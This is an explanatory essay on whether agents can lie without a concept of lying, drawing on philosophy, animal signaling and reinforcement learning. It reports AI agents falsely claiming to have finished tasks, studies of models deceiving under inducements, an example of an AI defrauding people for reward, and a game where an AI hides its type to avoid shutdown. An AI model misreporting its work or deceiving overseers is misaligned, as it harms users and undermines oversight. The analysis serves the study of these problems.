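# Whether an Agent Can Lie Without Any Concept of Lying

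## What counts as a lie, and what it means to lack the concept

People usually think that a liar knowingly says something they believe is false and wants the hearer to believe it. Animals and computer programs also produce false signals that benefit the sender, and in many cases it is doubtful that the sender has any notion of truth or of its audience's mind. Philosophers, biologists, economists and AI researchers take different approaches to whether such a sender can lie, and they do not all mean the same thing by "lie". In these discussions, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an insect or a program.

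Suppose a company trains a software agent to carry out office tasks and write a short report after each one. A grader awards points based on the report and seldom inspects the work. The agent earns more points for reporting that a task is finished than for admitting that part of it is not. After enough training, the agent reports tasks as finished whether or not they are. Many of these reports are false, and they earn points because the grader believes them. Nothing in this example requires the agent to have any idea of what a false report is.

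Commercial agents do make reports like these. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave five file-review jobs to twelve agents built on language models (networks trained on text), which could open files and run commands. They compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The test requires no judgement about intent, so it measures how common such reports are but not what causes them. Smyth and colleagues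 cite earlier work suggesting that training makes models sensitive to what graders reward, but they did not vary the training.

### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes something, picks an action, and sooner or later receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a modern system the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. During training, the agent repeatedly acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-average reward become more likely in similar circumstances and the rest less likely. For a language model the actions are pieces of text, so making a statement is one kind of action.

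In an invented example, the office agent starts training by reporting "finished" on one in ten unfinished tasks. The grader accepts nine in ten of these false reports, giving each one point, and gives nothing for those it catches, so a false report earns 0.9 points on average. Admitting that the task is unfinished always earns 0.3. The agent therefore has an incentive of 0.6 points to report falsely. An incentive here is a difference in payoff between two available actions, and it exists whether or not the agent represents it. Each false report that succeeds makes another more likely. The training algorithm uses the observation, the text and the reward, so whether a report is true affects training only if the grader checks. Developers call the general problem reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

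### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one appears as the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Under this definition, lying in the full sense has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true.

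The four conditions do not require the statement to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue and means to send them the wrong way, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a politician who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons it does not have makes a false statement but does not lie. A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes or wants.

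Lying is easily confused with being mistaken, misleading and deceiving. Suppose an auditor has opened twenty-five of forty files and writes to her client, "I have been through all forty." If she knows the real number and wants the client to think it was forty, she lies. If she lost count, she is mistaken, but she still misleads the client, because people can mislead by accident. Many philosophers define deceiving more narrowly, as intentionally causing a false belief, so if the client sees through her lie, she has not deceived him. She could also deceive him with a true sentence, such as "The files I opened are in good order", by letting him assume that she opened them all. Philosophers call this a palter.

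The auditor may instead neither know nor care how many files she opened, and write the sentence because audit letters usually contain it. Harry Frankfurt calls speech that is indifferent to truth "bullshit", and philosophers disagree about whether it is a kind of lying. The traditional definition excludes it because the speaker does not believe the statement is false. Seana Shiffrin, among others, counts an unqualified assertion as a lie if the speaker is agnostic about its truth. The office agent seems more like this auditor than the one who knows the number, although even the indifferent auditor understands what it would mean for her sentence to be false.

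Another tradition does not require intention for deception. Functional deception consists of misleading signals that a sender keeps sending because misleading benefits it. Accounts in this family, such as Artiga and Paternotte's *Deception* (2017) and Krstić's *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2023), focus on the function of a signal or behaviour, but not all of them require the sender to benefit.

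The economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) distinguishes lying from deception in another way that matters for an agent with no picture of its audience. In the model, a sender observes the state of the world θ and sends a message, and a receiver sees the message and acts. Some messages have an accepted meaning, represented as a set of states. For example, "The task is finished" means that θ is one of the finished states. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the actual θ, regardless of the receiver's reaction or the sender's purpose.

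Deception, by contrast, depends on how the audience interprets the message. Let μ(θ | m) be the probability that the receiver assigns to θ after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if the sender had another message n available, one that leaves θ some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

In words, the beliefs that m produces are a mixture of the beliefs n would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth entirely. Suppose the office agent finishes half its tasks, always reports "finished" for those, and also reports "finished" for half of the others. A reader who knows these habits and sees "finished" should conclude that there is a one in three chance the task is unfinished. If the agent had admitted that the task was unfinished, the reader would have been certain of it. A false "finished" is therefore a lie in Sobel's sense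 and also deceptive, with p equal to one third, even though the reader reasoned perfectly. If the agent instead reports "finished" every time to a reader who ignores its reports, half the reports are lies in Sobel's sense, but they don't deceive the reader.

Sobel holds that deception requires the sender to have a "theory of mind", a model of how the audience will take the message. But his equation includes only the receiver's beliefs, so an observer who knows those beliefs can apply it to a sender that has no such model. The equation therefore leaves out the deliberate attempt to deceive that is part of his informal description. A similar issue arises with his test for lying. He loosely describes a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, but in his basic model the sender always observes the state and so disbelieves exactly the statements that are false. An agent that doesn't track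 the state could make a false statement without believing it false.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The same gap between facts and beliefs separates two standards for speakers. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, defined them as follows, where S is any statement:

Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

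Someone who sincerely believes the earth is flat can say so honestly without being truthful, while Sartre's prisoner was dishonest because he said something true that he believed was false. Judging truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, but judging honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems of their day. They also worried about using honesty as a training target, because a system rewarded for both honesty and certain false statements could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehoods, which they call strategic delusion.

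An agent with no beliefs fails the honesty formula, strictly applied, whenever it states anything, even something true, because it does not believe what it states. It is still not a liar in the full sense, because that would require it to believe its statement is false.

### What an agent may lack

To say that an agent has no concept of lying can mean several things. The concept is an internal representation of one's own statement as false and as something that will mislead the hearer. Having it does not require the word "lie" or any disapproval of lying. An agent without it may lack:

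An agent may lack any record of the state its message is about. For example, when the office agent writes its report, nothing inside it differs according to whether its tasks are finished.

(b) The agent may lack any representation of the message as true or false. It registers that the task is unfinished and produces "finished" because that text has been rewarded in this situation, but it doesn't represent the mismatch between the message and the state of the task.

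(c) The agent may lack any model of the receiver's beliefs. It registers that the report is false, but represents the grader only as something that gives points after certain texts.

(d) The agent lacks the concept of lying itself. It registers the falsehood and can predict what the grader will believe, but it never combines the two to represent its own report as a falsehood that will mislead.

Each rung adds something that agents on earlier rungs lack. Behaviour gives some evidence of whether an agent is on the lowest rung, (a). An agent there has no record of whether a task is finished, so with everything else it observes held equal, it must report "finished" equally often for finished and unfinished tasks. An agent whose reports still vary with the facts must therefore have a record of some kind, but one whose reports do not vary may also have a record that its policy ignores.

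Smyth and colleagues checked each of the file-reviewing agents' claims against tool records that were already in the agent's context, the text available to the model as it writes. The model therefore had access to the relevant facts, but may not have used them. In the 2026 study *Why do models task game*, when models misreported their work, their earlier written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. Only evidence from inside a model could settle whether it registers that its statement is false.

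Researchers faced this problem with animals before they faced it with language models. In 1986 Robert Mitchell proposed four levels of animal deception, which *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) and *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) both describe with examples. Mitchell sorted deception mainly by how flexible the behaviour is and how it arises, whereas rungs (a) to (d) concern what the sender represents, so his levels match the rungs only approximately.

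| Mitchell's level | Rule the sender follows | Example | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Always look like p, or always do p | A butterfly whose wingtips resemble a predator's head | (a) |
| Two | Do p when q happens | An anglerfish that moves its worm-like lure only when prey is present | (a) |
| Three | Do p if p has brought a desired result before | A dog that limps because limping has earned it petting | (b) or (c) |
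| Four | Plan p, and revise it in light of how the receiver behaves | A chimpanzee that slows its approach to hidden food when a dominant rival is around | None: the sender intends to deceive |

The anglerfish shows why level two still belongs at (a). It registers its prey, but the lure's "message" is that there is a worm, and nothing suggests that the fish keeps track of worms. The dog, by contrast, presumably does register the state of its own paw.

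Level three is very close to a description of reinforcement learning. Courtland stresses that a sender at this level needs no beliefs about what the receiver believes. It wants an effect, and treats the receiver as a complicated object that produces the effect when handled in a certain way. Šekrst connects the boundary between levels three and four with Daniel Dennett's orders of intentionality. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world, and a second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Lying in the full sense requires a second-order system, because the liar wants the hearer to believe something.

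Observers often cannot tell which side of that boundary an animal is on. A captive gorilla once drew her keeper within reach by acting as if her arm were stuck. Mitchell classed this as level three, a trick she could have learned from its results. Šekrst adopts his classification but grants that one could equally say the gorilla expected the keeper to believe she was hurt. Language models are, if anything, harder to judge, because their training text is full of human lies and talk about lying. The wording of a model's false report is therefore poor evidence of what produced it.

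### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that an agent can lie without any concept of lying runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning makes an agent's actions more likely the more reward followed them, and its statements are among its actions.
2. In some situations a false statement earns more than a true one, because a receiver takes it to be true.
3. During training the agent sometimes makes such statements, and its observations distinguish the situations where they pay from those where they do not.
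4. The training rule works without the agent representing its statements as true or false, and without its representing the receiver's beliefs.
5. Therefore an agent can come to make false statements regularly, because they mislead, without any concept of lying.
6. Therefore an agent can lie without any concept of lying.

The step from 5 to 6 depends on the meaning of "lie". In the full sense, lying requires believing that one's statement is false. An agent at (a) or (b) has no such belief, so the conclusion is trivially false of it, and no experiment could show it lying. A strict reader could also deny that these agents make statements at all, because on a common philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, making a statement involves believing that one's words have a standard use in some language.

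An agent at (c) still cannot lie under the traditional definition, because without a model of the receiver's beliefs it cannot intend the receiver to believe anything. Some philosophers reject the requirement of an intention to deceive. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe", so an agent at (c) can lie in his sense if it can assert things at all. Rung (d) is harder to judge, because an agent there might believe its report false and aim to make the grader believe it, which would meet the traditional conditions, while never representing the report as misleading. Whether that is possible depends on whether a belief and an aim can together produce one statement without already amounting to the joined representation that defines the concept. For a defender of the argument, this rung is the most promising place to look for a full-sense lie, but the description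 of the office agent gives no reason to think it has reached (d).

If "lie" means functional deception, step 6 adds almost nothing to step 5. Step 5 is a substantive claim about what training can produce, and it could be false, or true only in rare conditions. Graders may check the work, so that false reports no longer earn reward, or the agent may never try the false statement that would have been rewarded. A false report may also earn reward without misleading anyone. If the grader is a script that searches for the word "finished", training can favour false reports even though no receiver has formed a false belief. It is then doubtful that these reports count as deception, even in the functional sense.

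Premise 4 also supports less than it may seem to, because it concerns what the training rule requires and leaves open what training produces. An agent that can tell true reports from false ones may be better at predicting which of them a grader will challenge, so reward could lead it to represent that distinction, which the argument does without. Step 5 would then still hold as a claim about what is possible, but it would misdescribe the most capable agents.

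Evans and colleagues reached step 6 more directly, by redefining the word. For AI systems, they call a statement a lie if it is false and strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, because the harm a lie does to its audience does not depend on whether the system believes it. In a more precise version, they consider many nearby situations in which the facts, or what the speaker has learned, are different. The statement is a lie if it tracks what would benefit the speaker across those situations and hardly tracks the facts. One could test the office agent this way without looking inside it, by varying how much of the task it completes and what the grader rewards, and seeing which its reports follow. This definition covers more than the ordinary use of the word does. Evans and colleagues concede that people with self-serving biases show a weak version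 of the same pattern, and they do not want to call all of those people liars.

People who accept the argument often conclude that developers must train honesty in directly. That conclusion needs an additional premise, because premise 2 would also be false if graders inspected the work.

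## How reward and planning can favour a false statement

The amount of checking needed to make false reports unprofitable depends on what the agent can gain and lose by them. Suppose the office agent has an unfinished task and can report either "done" or "not done". If the grader accepts a false "done", the agent earns B = 10 points. With probability q, a check catches the false report and the agent loses c = 10 points instead. Reporting "not done" always earns h = 2 points. The grader accepts every report that no check has caught, however often the agent has misled it before. Real receivers may become more suspicious, so this is the most favourable case for the false report.

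On average the false report earns

(1 − q)B − qc = B − q(B + c),

which is more than the honest report earns when

q < (B − h)/(B + c) = 8/20 = 0.4.

If the check catches one false report in four, a false report earns 5 points on average, against 2 for an honest one. If it catches one in two, a false report earns 0 on average, less than an honest one. The probability q of catching a false report depends on how likely the grader is to inspect it and how likely the grader is to notice that it is false. A grader who inspects half the reports and spots half the false ones they inspect catches only one false report in four.

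Developers can make the false report less attractive without adding checks. Raising the penalty from 10 to 30 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, and so does raising the reward for an honest "not done" from 2 to 6. If admitting failure earned the full 10 points, a false report would gain nothing even if nobody checked. But the agent would then have little reason to finish its tasks.

This calculation uses only payoffs and probabilities. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) likewise define an incentive to deceive without referring to anyone's beliefs or intentions. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the AI observes which. It chooses whether to help, and a human then chooses whether to shut it down. An unaligned AI gains 1 point by not helping and loses 1 by helping. It also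 gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. If the human shuts down every AI that does not help, an unaligned AI scores 9 by helping and −9 by not helping.

On their definition, roughly, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if three conditions hold: its best policy influences what the human does, that policy would have no such influence if the human could see the AI's type, and seeing the type would change what the human does. An analyst can check all three from the payoffs and the rules of the game.

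### One step of learning

An incentive affects a learning agent only if training finds it. In the simplest case, a single number θ sets the probability p that the agent says "done" about an unfinished task, through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes θ in whichever direction raises the average reward. The slope of the average reward, its gradient, is

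p(1 − p) × (average payoff of "done" − payoff of "not done").

Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5 and the check catches one false report in four. The payoff difference is 5 − 2 = 3, so the gradient is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A step of size 1 raises θ from 0 to 0.75 and p from 0.5 to about 0.68. Two more steps bring p to about 0.80 and then 0.87. If the check instead catches half of the false reports, the difference is −2, and the first step lowers p to about 0.38.

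The agent can learn from one report at a time, without knowing q or calculating these averages, by using the gradient-bandit rule, a textbook method that appears in course slides from McGill University (2022). After each action, the rule compares the reward with a running average of past rewards. The action becomes more likely if the reward was higher than the average and less likely if it was lower. The change is proportional to the difference and to 1 − π, where π is the probability the agent gave to the action it took.

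With a one-parameter version of the rule, a step size of 1 and an average reward of 3.5, which is the average at p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, three things can happen:

| Report and result | How often | Reward | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done", and no check catches it | 37.5% | 10 | +3.25 |
| "Done", and a check catches it | 12.5% | −10 | −6.75 |
| "Not done" | 50% | 2 | +0.75 |

Weighted by how often they happen, these changes average +0.75, the same as the gradient. Even the honest report makes the agent more likely to report falsely next time, because its 2 points are below average. In practice, training uses much smaller steps and many more reports, so the large individual changes mostly cancel out.

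θ only sets how often the agent makes false reports, so calling it a belief about lying would be an exaggeration. According to the textbook passage in the McGill University slides, a learned preference of this kind has no interpretation in terms of reward, so θ isn't even an estimate of how much reward those reports bring.

Whether a report is true affects this process only through the environment's check. If a faulty check penalised true reports of finished work, the agent would learn to stop making them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related point in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), arguing that the learner cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

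The difference matters when some tasks get more scrutiny than others. Suppose checks catch half of the false reports on one kind of task and a tenth on another, the two kinds are equally common, and the agent can tell them apart. If it always admits unfinished work, it earns 2 points per task. If it always says "done", it earns 0 on the closely checked tasks and 8 on the others, an average of 4. It does best by admitting unfinished work only on the closely checked tasks, which earns an average of 5. Byrnes compares this to a game-playing program that learns to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He also grants that training often fails to find the highest-reward policy.

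### Ignoring the truth and tracking it

So far the agent's task has always been unfinished. Suppose now that some tasks are finished, and that a true "done" also earns 10 points. If checks catch fewer than 40% of false reports, "done" is the better report whether or not the task is finished. Training can then produce an agent that says "done" in every state. Such an agent needs no record of whether the task is finished, so it may be on rung (a), the lowest. If it finishes nine tasks in ten, nine in ten of its reports are true, but it would make the same reports if it finished none.

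Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in current AIs that stop early and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. Those systems may still keep track of the state of the task.

With a different payoff, an agent's statements can depend entirely on the truth. Suppose a coin is in one of two boxes, and the agent sees which. The agent tells a receiver which box holds the coin, and the receiver trusts it and opens that box. The agent earns 1 point if the box is empty and nothing otherwise. Always saying "left" would succeed only half the time, so the agent does better by naming whichever box is empty.

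The agent has one parameter for each position of the coin, and each parameter sets the probability of naming the empty box. Naming the empty box earns 1 point more than naming the full one, so when both probabilities are 0.5, the gradient for each parameter is 0.25. Repeated gradient steps push both probabilities towards 1, so the trained agent says "right" when the coin is on the left and "left" when it is on the right.

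The agent that always names the empty box sends only false messages, but a receiver who knew its habit could find the coin every time by opening the other box. A receiver who knew that an agent always says "done" would learn nothing from that report about a particular task, even when the report was true. How often an agent says something false is therefore a separate question from how much its statements depend on the facts.

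This complicates the behavioural test that Evans and colleagues propose, which checks whether statements track the facts or the speaker's benefit. The two-box agent's message changes whenever the coin moves, so in one sense it tracks the facts perfectly, but it is never true. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to check whether a statement tends to be true as the facts change, not just whether it changes with them.

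The two-box agent must register where the coin is, so it is above rung (a), but it does not need to represent its message as false. Its policy consists of two rules, each linking a position to a word. If receivers used "left" for the right-hand box and "right" for the left-hand one, the same rules would make the agent truthful. The messages are false because of how receivers use the words, and the policy contains no separate record of that use.

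*Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)* reports that dogs showed the location of food less often to a competitive human partner, and sometimes showed that partner an empty location. Unlike the two-box agent, they got no food for doing so, although they may at first have expected the leftover piece, so the result is weak evidence that reward had taught them to mislead.

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Cecilia Heyes (1998) reviewed similar claims about apes and monkeys. She concluded that every behaviour researchers had taken as a sign that these animals have concepts of mental states could instead have arisen by chance, through learned associations, or through inferences about things the animals could observe. The two-box agent arrives at a false message through learned associations. An agent could also arrive at one through inferences about observable things.

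### Planning a false statement

A planning agent predicts what will happen after each message it could send and picks the one with the best predicted result. If P(a | m) is the predicted probability that the receiver takes action a after message m, and U(a) is the payoff to the agent, it chooses the message with the highest value of

Σ P(a | m) U(a),

where the sum runs over the receiver's possible actions.

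Suppose the coin is in the left box, and the agent predicts a 95% chance that the receiver will open the box it names and a 5% chance that the receiver will open the other. The expected payoff is 0.95 for saying "right" and 0.05 for saying "left", so the agent says "right". It could have learned how receivers respond by watching people who always told the truth. It doesn't need to have sent a false message before or been rewarded for one.

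To choose a false statement by planning, an agent needs a model of how receivers respond, but it doesn't need a concept of falsehood or a representation of what receivers believe. Heyes uses two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert, to show how tracking observable facts differs from representing a mental state. Al may notice that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. On Heyes's account, Al has the concept of seeing only if he treats Bert's seeing the predator as a further fact that explains why Bert runs away. Similarly, a planner could predict that people will open the box it names, yet not represent any belief that makes them open it.

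A change in payoffs can show whether habit or planning produced a false message. Suppose the two-box agent now earns its point when the receiver opens the full box. An agent that acts only on learned habits will keep naming the empty box until enough new rewards have changed those habits. A planner that knows about the change can tell the truth in its next message. Neither result would show whether the agent has a concept of lying, because a planner can switch from false to true messages just by comparing which box it predicts the receiver will open after each message.

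However, a planner that deals with many people in many situations would benefit from representing their beliefs. Someone who thinks the coin is on the right will probably open the right-hand box, but may also bet on it or tell a friend. The planner can predict all of these actions from a model of that person's beliefs, but not from a model that covers only box-opening. Better planning may well lead an agent to develop the concept of lying, even though planning does not require it.

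In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, Byrnes gives an example of an AI that would probably need such a model. A developer gives an AI a real bank account and trains it by reinforcement learning, with positive reward when the balance rises and negative reward when it falls. Byrnes expected that the methods available when he wrote would probably achieve nothing, but he suggested that more powerful methods might produce an AI that tricks people into wiring it money by sending them targeted fraudulent emails. The reward depends only on the balance, so the developer would be rewarding these lies without mentioning truth or lying.

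Byrnes describes the emails as "full of deliberate lies", and he counts something as deception only if the AI knowingly gives a person false or misleading information. His example therefore supports the claim that ordinary rewards can favour lying, but it does not describe an agent that lacks the concept of lying. The AI could, however, defraud people without knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it. Byrnes uses the example to distinguish deception in general from deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to hide a different goal.

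Byrnes accepts that honesty is often the best policy, but he expects capable AIs to exploit the exceptions unless developers find a specific way to prevent it. Knowing what honesty is would not be enough to stop them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines someone with no innate social drives watching a man queue for ice cream. She learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless she already wants some. Similarly, an agent could learn that people value honesty and what they will believe if it lies, and use both facts in its plans.

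He makes this argument about agents that learn mainly from reward. He thinks language models are different because they take many of their habits from human writing, which contains plenty of both honest behaviour and deception.

Language models can also respond to an incentive that they only read about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. To check a report, a verifier replaces one part at a time and tests whether the answer changes. Checking every part requires many model runs, so one natural rule is to check mainly the parts a model reports as important.

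Under that rule, honest reports can lose points. Each check estimates a part's influence from only a few trials, so even an accurate report usually differs from the estimate. If changing a part alters the answer half the time, a truthful report loses about 0.08 points on average in a check with three trials. A model that reports that no part had any influence avoids all checks and loses nothing.

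Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models the payoffs and had them choose how to report. The models switched almost deterministically between truthful and suppressed reports as the checking rule changed. Models can evidently choose a misleading report when told that it earns a higher payoff. Because the experiment stated the payoffs, it did not test whether the models would discover the incentive for themselves.

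### What the argument needs

The argument that a false statement can win out depends on four conditions:

1. The channel has an established meaning, so receivers act differently on different messages.
2. There is a payoff gap: a false message that succeeds earns more than a true one.
3. Exploration, the agent's trying out of different actions, reaches the false message.
4. Checks are weak enough that the false message still pays on average.

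A false message can give an agent an advantage only if the receiver's behaviour depends on what the agent says. *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* (Epstein, Lanza and Skinner, 1980) describes a laboratory case in which one pigeon used learned symbols to inform another accurately about hidden colours. Once a bird acts on such symbols, a wrong symbol can make it choose wrongly.

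Exploration matters because the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient is tiny when the agent almost never makes false reports. At p = 0.001 and q = 0.25, the gradient is about 0.003, which is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. The agent would need more than 300 steps of size 1 to reach p = 0.5, even though the reward for a false report is unchanged. An agent that learns from individual reports might also go a long time without making a false one. At p = 0.001, it has about a 37% chance of never saying "done" in 1,000 unfinished tasks.

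*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a given input is close to zero if the rewards for the model's own outputs hardly vary, even when much better outputs exist. A bonus question in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh covers the extreme case, in which some actions start with zero probability. An agent that learns only from actions it has tried would never discover that such an action is rewarded.

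Language models usually have some tendency to make false claims before reward training begins, because their training text includes people making such claims. A planner needs even less exploration, because it can choose a false message it has never sent before, as long as it considers the message and predicts its effect.

Recent tests of language models give some support to the conditions about payoffs and checks. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of tasks that differed only in an added inducement, such as a potential benefit, a threat, or a gap in checking. In one kind of deceptive report, a model claimed that a download had succeeded after the software had returned an error. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, potential benefits led to the highest deception rates in eight of the nine models. Another AI model judged the reports,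 and its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100.

Threats led to the lowest rates in seven of the models, which the simple payoff calculation does not predict. Threatening an agent for admitting failure lowers h, and each point taken off h widens the payoff gap by a full point, whereas each point added to B widens it by only 1 − q, because the agent receives B only when no check catches it. But the prompts did not put benefits and threats on a common scale, so the models may have treated the benefits as larger.

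The evidence on whether checks reduce deception is also mixed. With inducements, the deception rate was 37.2% in software engineering, the lowest of any field, and above 70% in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that software tests make false claims easier to expose. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in about 68% and 64% of coding tasks, compared with 36% of tool-use tasks. Coding and tool-use tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check, so a better test would change only the check.

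Adding more inducements can reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a single incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of runs and refused the task in 24.2%. After they added a threat, conflicting goals and a gap in checking, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious, and many of the model's responses contained safety warnings. The simple calculation for the office agent leaves out refusal, because that agent could choose only between "done" and "not done".

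## When a false signal counts as deception though nobody intends it

The two-box agent's messages are false only because receivers already use "left" for the left-hand box. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game for studying how signals acquire such uses. Biologists and philosophers now use it to define deception without referring to intentions. If one of their definitions is right, an agent can deceive without any concept of lying.

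### How signals acquire meaning

*Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes Lewis's game, in which a sender sees the world but can only make signs, and a receiver can act but sees only the signs. Both want the same act in each state of the world. The players in this game maintain a system of signs through rational choice and common knowledge, but players that cannot reason can build one by trial and error.

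*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives an example in which a sender sees whether a predator is near and sends signal A or signal B, and a receiver then flees or stays. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Every urn starts with two balls, one for each option, and the players draw at random to choose. If the receiver flees from a real predator, or stays when there is none, each player puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. Suppose the first success comes when the sender sees a predator and sends signal A. Its predator urn now holds two balls for signal A and one for signal B, so the next time it sees a predator it sends signal A with probability 2/3.

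When the two states are equally likely, this process is certain to end in a code in which one signal reliably goes with predators and makes the receiver flee, and the other goes with safety. Chance early in the process determines which signal takes which role. Nothing in the urns represents truth or the other player.

Once there is a code, a signal changes the probabilities of the states for a receiver who knows the sender's habits. For a state s and a signal m,

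P(s | m) / P(s) = P(m | s) / P(m).

The signal makes a state more probable exactly when the sender uses it more often in that state than it does overall.

If these changes in probability are all there is to meaning, it is hard to see how a signal could be false. In the blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis imagines someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. The word might mean "dog", in which case the speaker lies one time in five, or it might mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the speaker never lies. The probabilities alone fit the second reading.

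### Benefit in place of intention

In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms used these changes in probability to define deception. On his definition, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and doing so benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why the sender's benefit replaces intention. The traditional definition requires intention in order to exclude accidents. Skyrms wanted a theory that also covered bacteria, which exchange signals but probably have no mental life. Requiring a benefit to the sender also excludes accidents, because natural selection or learning can reinforce signals that benefit the sender. Davis treats rewards in signaling games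 similarly: behavior that earns more reward happens more often, whether or not anyone enjoys the reward.

Skyrms also drops the requirement of a false belief. A big poker bet may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may raise enough doubt to make him fold. On Skyrms's account, that shift in the opponent's probabilities is enough to mislead him.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate the definition with a game from Skyrms's book, played by members of an imaginary species. A female is land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. She signals to a male, who then chooses where they will mate. Each cell gives her payoff, then his.

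| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-dwelling (S1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious (S2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose land-dwelling and amphibious females both send signal M1, and aquatic females send M2. A male who receives M1 knows the female is either land-dwelling or amphibious, with equal probability. Dry land or water would earn him 5 on average, and the beach would earn him 8, so he chooses the beach.

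When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability of the false state S1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets a payoff of 10, whereas she would have got 2 if the male had known her type. He gets 8 instead of 10. The signal meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception.

### Why Skyrms's test is too broad

Fallis and Lewis think that M1 does not mislead the male. They compare it with a shell game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds nothing. If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state (that it is under the first) has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But the probability of the true state has risen by the same amount, and the player now knows one place where the ball is not. M1 changes the male's probabilities in the same way.

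On Skyrms's test, two misleading steps can also add up to an improvement. Suppose S1 is true and some evidence moves the probabilities of the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). That evidence is misleading because it makes S2, a false state, more probable. Further evidence that moves the probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is also misleading, because it makes S3 more probable. Yet after both steps the true state is more probable than at the start, and each false state is less probable.

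Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. They leave open how to measure accuracy, because specialists disagree about it, but M1 makes the male's probabilities more accurate under all the proposed measures.

A small change to the females' habits produces a signal that does mislead. Suppose land-dwelling females send M1 seven times in nine and M2 otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send a third signal. After M1, the male assigns probability 7/9 to land-dwelling and 2/9 to amphibious. The beach is still his best choice, with an expected payoff of 8 against about 7.8 for dry land. When an amphibious female sends M1, she lowers the probability he assigns to the truth from 1/3 to 2/9, so the signal misleads him even though he has taken full account of the females' habits. Every female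 earns the maximum of 10, and neither side can gain by changing alone.

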